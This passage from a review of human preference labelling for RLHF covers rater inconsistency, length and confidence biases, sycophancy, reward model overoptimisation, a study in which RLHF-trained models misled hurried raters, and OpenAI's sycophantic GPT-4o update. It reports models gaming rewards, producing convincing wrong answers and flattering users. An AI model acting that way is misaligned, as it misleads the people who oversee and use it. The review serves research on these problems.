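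Ghafouri and colleagues do not discuss whether strict raters look consistent because their scores bunch at the top of the scale. On the 15-point test, a rater who scored everything between 90 and 100 could never count as inconsistent. The ratio mostly corrects for this, because her variance would be small everywhere. But suppose two raters each give five harmless prompts a score of 0. One then gives five prompts on a harmful theme 100 each, so her ratio is 0. The other scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to severity, so her ratio is about 0.7.

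Both of these raters might give exactly the same scores a week later, but the one who distinguishes between degrees of harm counts as less consistent and also has a lower average. This could explain part of the study's strong correlation (−0.65) between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm score. Researchers could find out how much by having people score the same prompts twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model, which is what a developer would most want to know.

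### Objections to the diagnosis

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against using a single noise model to absorb the inconsistencies, even a more elaborate Bradley–Terry model with separate terms for each rater and item, because different causes need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude but reword a question that raters misunderstood, and a single model would blur the two. They also say that inconsistent raters lean towards permissive harm scores, a bias that ordinary noise models handle badly. That point is weaker if scores bunching at the top of the scale explain part of the pattern.

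Another objection is that current methods work well enough because errors average out over many labels. The researchers reply that reactions to wording may not average out when raters share them, but concede that they do not know how common these reactions are in real training data or how much they affect finished models.

Carelessness would explain inconsistent ratings more simply than missing preferences would. However, Ghafouri and colleagues write that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content, though they give no figures for the raters who passed. Careless clicking would explain the greeting's three scores at least as well as a missing preference would, but a developer would want to discard the labels in either case.

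One practical objection is the cost of repeating questions, but the researchers estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Another is that human preferences may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers accept that this could happen, but note that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human judgment.

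### Training people to fit the formula

When people's choices don't fit the formula that a developer uses to interpret them, the developer can look for a better formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the second approach, using simple computer games in which a vehicle moves across a grid. In the main game, each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these values and then said which of two short paths they preferred. The researchers used an algorithm, which was not given the values, to estimate them from the choices.

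People who share these goals can still choose differently. Suppose path A goes three squares away from the destination and collects a coin, while path B goes three squares towards it. A has earned −2 points and B −3. A formula based on partial return, the points earned along the path, predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. But A ends six squares further from the destination than B, so the vehicle will finish five points behind if it takes A. A formula based on regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play, predicts that people will choose B more than 99% of the time.

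The researchers tried to move people towards one formula or the other.

| Intervention | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

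In the last experiment, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They also tried rewording the question in a game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. In that game, neither new question significantly shifted people towards the formula it was meant to, and one significantly shifted them towards a different formula.

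Choices that fit a formula better are an improvement only if the algorithm learns people's goals better from them, which it did in most of the experiments. But when people had learned to choose by partial return and then played the same game, their choices fitted that formula better, yet the algorithm learned less from them than from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering goals from partial return, but they conclude that all the training led to better-learned goals, which contradicts this result. Most groups were also very small.

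The researchers say their method changes how people express their preferences without changing the underlying goals. That is plausible in these games because the researchers had taught everyone what a coin was worth and could check the algorithm against those values. A developer asking whether an answer is harmful has no such values to check against. If raters form their view during the training, the training will shape the view that the labels are supposed to measure, and the closer fit to the formula will look like success.

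Making the question more specific is easier to defend. The paper points out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. When asked "Which do you prefer?", people have to guess whether to judge the outcome or the decision. A developer who tells them which to judge improves the measurement, provided the developer reports the labels as answers to that narrower question. For now, the choice between these formulas matters little for most chatbots, because raters usually judge one answer at a time, and in that case the formulas make the same predictions. It will matter more when people rate tasks with many steps.

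### Whether preferences are the right target

Even stable preferences may be the wrong thing to train on. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach. Its main assumptions are that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy its user's preferences or the combined preferences of many people.

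One argument against treating preferences as basic is that people construct them from reasons and values. Two raters may both choose a warm reply, one because it is kind and the other because it is flattering. Their labels are identical, but their reasons would favour different answers to someone whose presentation is bad. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that a ranking of A over B over C does not record why anyone holds it. Some values may also be hard to trade off on a single scale. A person may be unable to say how much comfort would make up for a small lie, but giving each answer a single score assumes that she can.

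The mathematics adds a difficulty. The usual model of imperfect choice extends the Bradley–Terry formula with a number β for how reliably a person picks what she values more:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B)))

U is the value she places on each answer. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the answer she values more. But we can infer only β multiplied by the difference in value from her choices. A 60% win rate fits a careful rater who sees a small difference or a careless one who sees a large difference. It also fits a rater with a negative β and reversed values, who tends to choose the answer she values less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd readings, so a developer has to bring in outside assumptions about how people choose.

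Preferences can also change in response to the system meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a chatbot that respects what its users want from one that has taught them to want what it offers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that many preference datasets consist largely of nonsensical conversations, in which raters pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. Better prompts could fix that problem, but they would not answer the other objections.

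Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. The standards for a good assistant might include correcting a client's mistake even if the client would rather hear agreement.

The best defence of preferences starts with their usefulness. Even critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. The approach can also tolerate some inconsistency by treating it as a sign of a weak preference, and it leaves the decision with the person concerned. Someone who wants a blunt reply doesn't have to justify herself, whereas a standard of good assistance could let other people overrule her. The critics accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale, so the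 dispute is mostly about general-purpose assistants.

Negotiated standards would also face the problem of non-attitudes, because someone still has to ask people which standards they accept. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" might get more or less support than "AI should not deceive users". People often find it easier to have a view about a choice between two concrete replies. Negotiation lets participants hear one another's reasons and change their minds, but no developer could hold a negotiation for each of a million comparisons. It would be more workable to negotiate the standards and use preference labels to choose among answers that meet them.

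## What moves a label besides quality

A rater can honestly report a firm preference and still be swayed by something nobody asked her to judge. If she chooses the longer of two answers, her label is the same whether the extra sentences told her something useful or only made the answer look more thorough.

Researchers can find out which it was in several ways. They can have people mark specific errors and calculate how much each type lowers the overall score. They can change one feature of an answer, such as its tone, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They can also compare ordinary labels with those of people who checked the answers carefully. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used all three methods across two experiments.

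### Specific errors behind an overall score

The researchers began with 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were human-written texts from the source datasets. One group of crowd workers on Prolific scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance, factual mistakes or refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers collected 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

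They then used a regression to estimate how far each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistencies (answers that misrepresent information from the prompt). Four types, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so this is weak evidence about how much raters mind them.

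Factual errors may have had a low weight because the people giving overall scores didn't notice them, not because they tolerated them. Those marking errors were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes reading the prompt and both answers, looking for every type of error and checking the facts. If their marks were unreliable, the regression would also underestimate how much factual errors mattered.

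Agreement about factual errors, measured by AC1, was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good, compared with 0.94 for refusals. But AC1 can be high when one label is rare, even if raters mark answers at random. Raters who each marked 16% of answers at random would score about 0.63. Combining four such raters' marks by the paper's rule would flag about 7% of answers, close to the 6% the paper reports on average. The published figures are therefore compatible with raters agreeing about factual errors little more often than they would by chance.

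The researchers also included trick items, in which they replaced one answer with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, although moving an answer to a different prompt doesn't make its true statements false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge everything else about it. This kind of check can catch raters who aren't reading, but passing it doesn't show that they can judge facts separately from overall quality.

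Asking people about errors can also change the preference researchers are trying to explain. The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, which followed the errors more closely than scores from a separate group that had never seen the error list. The main analysis therefore used the separate group's scores.

### Confident answers and missed errors

For the second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 answers and collected 7,200 annotations. They instructed the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language, and showed raters the answers without these instructions. Separate groups gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

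Telling a model to sound confident might also change how often it is wrong, so the authors carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
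| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers found fewer errors than the authors under every instruction, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The two groups also disagreed about which tone made answers more accurate, so a developer who relied on the crowd workers' error annotations would conclude that telling a model to sound authoritative makes it more truthful.

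Crowd workers also marked inconsistencies with the prompt less often than the authors did, in 2.6% of assertive answers compared with 19.3%. Raters could find these errors by comparing the answer with the prompt, so a lack of specialist knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Part of the overall gap may come from how the researchers combined the marks. In the first experiment, they took the majority of four raters and counted a tie as half an error. If each rater independently spotted 30% of real errors, this method would count only about 22% of them. A majority vote leaves out errors that only a careful minority notices. The voting rule could explain why the crowd's figures are low, but not why they fell when the tone became more confident.

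The authors' figures are also imprecise because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction. The 24.6% represents about 14 answers and the 12.5% about six, which is too few to establish that assertive answers contained more errors. However, the gap between the crowd's and the authors' figures for assertive answers is too large to be chance.

Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. The correlation with assertiveness doesn't establish that raters reward confidence. A model may hedge less when it has a good answer, and a rater who likes an answer may perceive it as more assertive. The wording of the instructions makes the second effect more likely, because they asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be more persuasive.

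The hidden instructions provide better evidence about cause, because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive answers received slightly higher quality scores and cautious answers the lowest. But the instructions changed more than tone. The cautious one raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to produce shorter answers with fewer factual claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make regular gin instead, so a low score for that answer would not show a bias against caution.

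The experiment used models from 2023 and crowd workers with no special training. Hosking and colleagues served as the experts themselves, although they knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an assertive answer. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, and suggest that trained and well-motivated raters might do better.

Even with these limits, the result shows why attention and agreement don't guarantee an accurate label. Most raters passed the attention checks, and their mistakes on assertive answers went in the same direction. As in the earlier calculation with a shared misconception, recruiting more raters of the same kind would make the label more stable but not more accurate.

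### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested for a length preference by calculating how often the longer of two answers was the preferred one. This was true 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 examples in which people compared answers to open-ended questions. The figure was 59.6% for answers on the technical forum Stack Exchange and 63.1% for a set of conversations. Only the WebGPT figure concerns raters, because the forum preferences came from upvotes and a language model generated the preferred and rejected answers in the conversations.

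A 55.7% win rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of only 0.23. However, a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on the WebGPT labels predicted just 61.5% of choices correctly, so the length rule alone achieved about half of the model's improvement over guessing. Reward models can magnify such a tendency, as the next section explains.

Singhal and colleagues point out that longer answers may contain more useful information, so the 55.7% doesn't mean that raters were wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem, which suggests they weren't simply rewarding length.

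A regression can estimate how much of a preference remains after allowing for length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies this formula to reward models, and researchers can use it for raters too:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × (length of A − length of B)

P is the probability that A wins, β₁ is the effect of each extra word, and β₀ is the preference when both answers are equally long. Suppose raters prefer chatbot A 60% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.41, and A's answers are 100 words longer on average. If β₁ is 0.003, length accounts for about 0.30 of the gap. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%. Some public leaderboards adjust for style in a similar way.

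Adjusting for length also removes credit for extra sentences that helped the reader. If A's longer answers contain more lists, the regression's estimate of the length effect may include the appeal of the lists unless researchers measure both.

Rewriting the answers avoids some of these problems. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had the model rewrite each altered answer back into a plain one and compared the altered answer with that plain version. Three raters judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For every feature except vagueness, the raters had passed Prolific's assessment for AI tasks, and they had to justify each choice.

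On average, these raters leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions; the correlation between a feature and their choice was −0.12. This is encouraging, but the changes were often crude. In one example of added length, a plain sentence about exercise strengthening muscles became a much longer one about "muscular fortification through resistance training". Raters who reject that sentence may still favour an answer with two unnecessary but well-written paragraphs.

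Raters seemed to like lists. The models tested preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues say the reward models preferred lists as much as the raters did.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a newer analysis of existing labels, also reports that length had limited influence, as did sentiment and politeness. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Refusals made little difference either, unlike in Hosking and colleagues' study, where most requests were reasonable and a refusal was usually a failure.

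Some researchers use human choices as the baseline for measuring length bias in AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers four languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. This method measures how closely a judge imitates raters, but a bias they share equally would show up as zero.

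### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. To find out whether preference labels reward it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data for Anthropic's early assistant. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

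P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same labels.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, though sounding authoritative had a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, so the labels reflected both accuracy and agreement with the user. Either effect would be hard to notice in a single comparison.

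The analysis has two main weaknesses. GPT-4 rated which answer was more truthful and, like a person, may have rated confident answers as more truthful than they were. Raters may also have responded to features outside the 23. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with individual features left out, and the general pattern held, but this can't rule out the influence of a feature they never measured.

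They also ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brain. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then compared each pair without internet access.

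The crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers counted a misconception as harder if another model, Claude 2, rated it more likely to be true. The hardest group included some debatable claims, such as that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the misconceptions may be true. In those cases, choosing the answer that agreed with the user could have been reasonable.

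The workers were also judging someone else's conversation, so the answer was not agreeing with them. The experiment therefore shows how often a persuasive falsehood fools people who can't look it up, not how much they like being told they are right. In Anthropic's original data, raters wrote the prompts themselves, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs often matched the rater's own.

This difference may help explain why raters in a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the more flattering answer only about half the time. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, but the raters had not written them. The estimate comes from 100 pairs, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. The result suggests that independent raters are not strongly drawn to flattery addressed to someone else, but it doesn't show how the person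 being flattered would react.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's labels along with votes from Chatbot Arena and the Community Alignment dataset. Its grading method accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

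Raters favor agreement slightly in their preference labels, but some of that agreement is deserved, so these findings don't support the broader claim that raters like flattery. The newer studies don't settle how tone affects error detection, because none of them repeated Hosking and colleagues' comparison between crowd workers and people who had carefully checked the facts.

### When length or tone is part of what people want

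Whether a feature is a confounder depends on what the label is meant to measure. People's preference for lists is the finding if a developer wants to know which layout they find easier to read, but it is a source of error if the developer wants to know which answer is more accurate.

Length is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer when it adds something the reader wanted, such as a missing step or a useful example. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, using short and long versions of correct mathematical answers. It aims to prevent length from making a wrong answer beat a right one, rather than to achieve "global length neutrality". It also warns that newer reward models can overcorrect and penalise length. The same standard seems sensible for human labels, since a user who prefers a fuller explanation of a correct answer isn't making a mistake.

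Confidence is useful when it matches how likely the answer is to be right. A doctor who states a clear diagnosis plainly is more helpful than one who hedges, and raters have good reason to prefer the plain statement. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, however, the confident tone came from a hidden instruction and was no evidence of accuracy, yet raters found fewer errors in responses that had it.

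*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer worse. Comforting someone or agreeing with a correct claim would not qualify. In a small pilot, three people applied these conditions to 48 conversations and agreed on the final classification 86.1% of the time, with an alpha of 0.67. Two of the three had co-written the paper, which presents the result only as preliminary evidence.

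To test whether the warm reply to the nervous speaker won partly because it was longer, a developer could lengthen the blunt reply without making it kinder or more informative, then show the pair to other raters. If the blunt reply won more often than before, length would be part of the explanation.

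## What happens when a model is trained on the labels

A slight preference among annotators for longer or more confident-sounding answers changes few individual labels. Training can turn that preference into a strong tendency in the model, because it pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores higher, even when the difference in scores is small.

### Quality, approval and predicted approval

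*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward". True quality is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Measuring it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do routinely. Developers instead collect rater approval, usually from individuals working under a time limit. Predicted approval is the reward model's score, and it is the only one of the three that training uses directly.

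Approval departs from quality whenever raters miss an error, and predicted approval adds the reward model's own mistakes about what raters would choose.

Developers can often see when a model has exploited the reward model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues give the example of a 2017 summarisation system that learned to score well on an automatic measure while writing barely readable summaries. Anyone who read a few of them would notice. But if a model exploits the raters' own mistakes, people reading its answers may miss the problem because they approve of the answers too.

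### How training amplifies a preference

RLHF looks for the model that maximises the average predicted approval minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average of r(y) − β × KL

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for an answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model does. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing.

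At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r_A − r_B) / β). If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model that fits the raters' choices, this multiplier is the odds that raters prefer A to B, raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would end up giving each as often as raters prefer it. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is the tenth power of the raters' odds.

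In this invented example, a model responds to a question with either a confident wrong answer or a hedged correct one, and at first gives each half the time. Hurried raters choose the confident answer 55% of the time, because it reads better and they can't check it. Raters with time to look up the facts choose it 20% of the time. The table shows the results for β = 0.1, including a mixed case in which one label in five comes from an unhurried rater.

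| Raters | Prefer the wrong answer | Score gap | Training multiplies its odds by | Model gives it after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 55% | +0.20 | 7.4 | 88% of the time |
| Mixed | 48% | −0.08 | 0.45 | 31% of the time |
| Unhurried | 20% | −1.39 | 0.000001 | About once in a million |

All three rows use the same question, answers and training algorithm, so the labelling protocol determines whether training makes the wrong answer more or less likely. Collecting more hurried labels would not change the result, but the wrong answer stops gaining once about one label in seven comes from an unhurried rater.

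Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and a reward model must estimate the score gap from many other comparisons. But the same arithmetic applies to broader tendencies. In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If a reward model turned this preference into a fixed bonus for the longer of two answers, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the longer answer's odds by about ten.

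### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Developers had often seen answers get worse when they trained too hard on a reward model, but measuring the effect with people would have taken a very large number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and defined its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them.

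They then optimised answers against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the large model's score R:

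best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = a / 2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model would make the gains smaller than predicted but would not reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

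Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. The penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped training at an earlier point on the curve but did not raise the curve, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

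*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a rule for how much training a given number of labels can support. If M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Training past the point where the KL divergence reaches roughly ln M risks over-optimisation. By this rule, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth.

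This newer study also uses a large reward model as the ground truth, so neither it nor the 2022 study tests whether raters approve of the right things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their curves show predicted approval diverging from actual approval, and would look the same if the raters had been wrong from the start.

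### Answers that persuade raters without being right

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the other gap, between approval and quality, using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

The researchers recruited 35 raters for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. These raters had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers collected judgments on 250 items for each task, covering the model's output before and after RLHF. They didn't tell raters which version had produced each output, and they paid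 more for correct judgments.

Training on the reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so the reward for the programming task was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

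| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three rows. In the first, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong. Judging by the sampling method, that is roughly 100 items per row, but increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to dismiss as chance.

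Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in each setup, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they did not put in less effort. Those programs tended to be harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

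As a check, the researchers also trained models on correctness itself. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so nobody could read one properly in three minutes. The time limit is a reasonable imitation of hurried labelling, but it applied only to the final evaluation. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. Unlike the invented example, the experiment therefore does not compare training on hurried labels with training on careful ones.

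### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 blog post for the machine learning conference that published the original paper, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs may explain much of that paper's result. They found the bugs while trying to build on its code.

In both reading setups, the reward model scored each argument without seeing the passage, so its score could reflect only whether the argument sounded like ones people approve of, not whether it was right. The original paper's appendix supports this, since the passage is not among the reward model inputs it lists. The model being trained saw little of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to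 answer. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

The programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to follow.

Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one setup, the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. They therefore did not reproduce the original pattern, in which the reward rose but correctness did not.

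The rerun changed several things at once, so they also tried the new model and prompts with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but it cannot fully explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose. The post attributes that fall entirely to the missing text.

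Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the study with human raters. A more accurate model could still become more convincing on the questions it gets wrong, and the figures for wrongly approved answers measure this. Chandna and colleagues examined only part of the programming setup, and said they would be somewhat surprised if its problems accounted for most of the effect there.

They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products that learned from user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' labels in the standard way.

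In an earlier version of the critique, posted in December 2025, the original authors replied that they had intended the reward models to be flawed, because real raters don't have time to check a long article either. They added that many training systems cut off long text. They stood by calling the behaviour unintended because they had never prompted or rewarded deception, but accepted that others might define "unintended" differently.

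This is a better defense of the reward model than of the shortened passages. A reward model that never sees the passage crudely imitates a rater who has no time to read it. But hiding the passage from the model being trained does not imitate any rater, and it leaves the model with few ways to raise its score except by sounding convincing. The original paper called its training procedure standard and did not mention the cuts. However, its model did become more accurate when rewarded for correctness, so some learning was possible, though it is unclear whether that run used the shortened passages.

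The human results still support the narrower claim that if the reward cannot detect errors, training can produce wrong answers that hurried people approve more often. They do not show how common this is in a well-built system. The programming result is less weakened than the rest of the study, but its reward came from two simple tests, not from preference labels.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

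The case of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, involved labels from users instead of paid raters. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on Friday 25 April 2025, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

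OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

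OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

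OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test of this update relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to get. The expert testers could offer only impressions, but they were comparing the model with OpenAI's Model Spec, a written standard that discourages sycophancy. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem after release, so such feedback can expose faults as well as contribute to them.

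OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback and to give users more control over the chatbot's personality.

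The episode is good evidence that users can rate a model favourably while it behaves in ways its own developer considers unsafe, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the behaviour. OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It published no comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, and no figures for how sycophantic the model became. Its account also doesn't measure how the flattery affected users, which requires a different kind of experiment.

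### A test that changed only one reward

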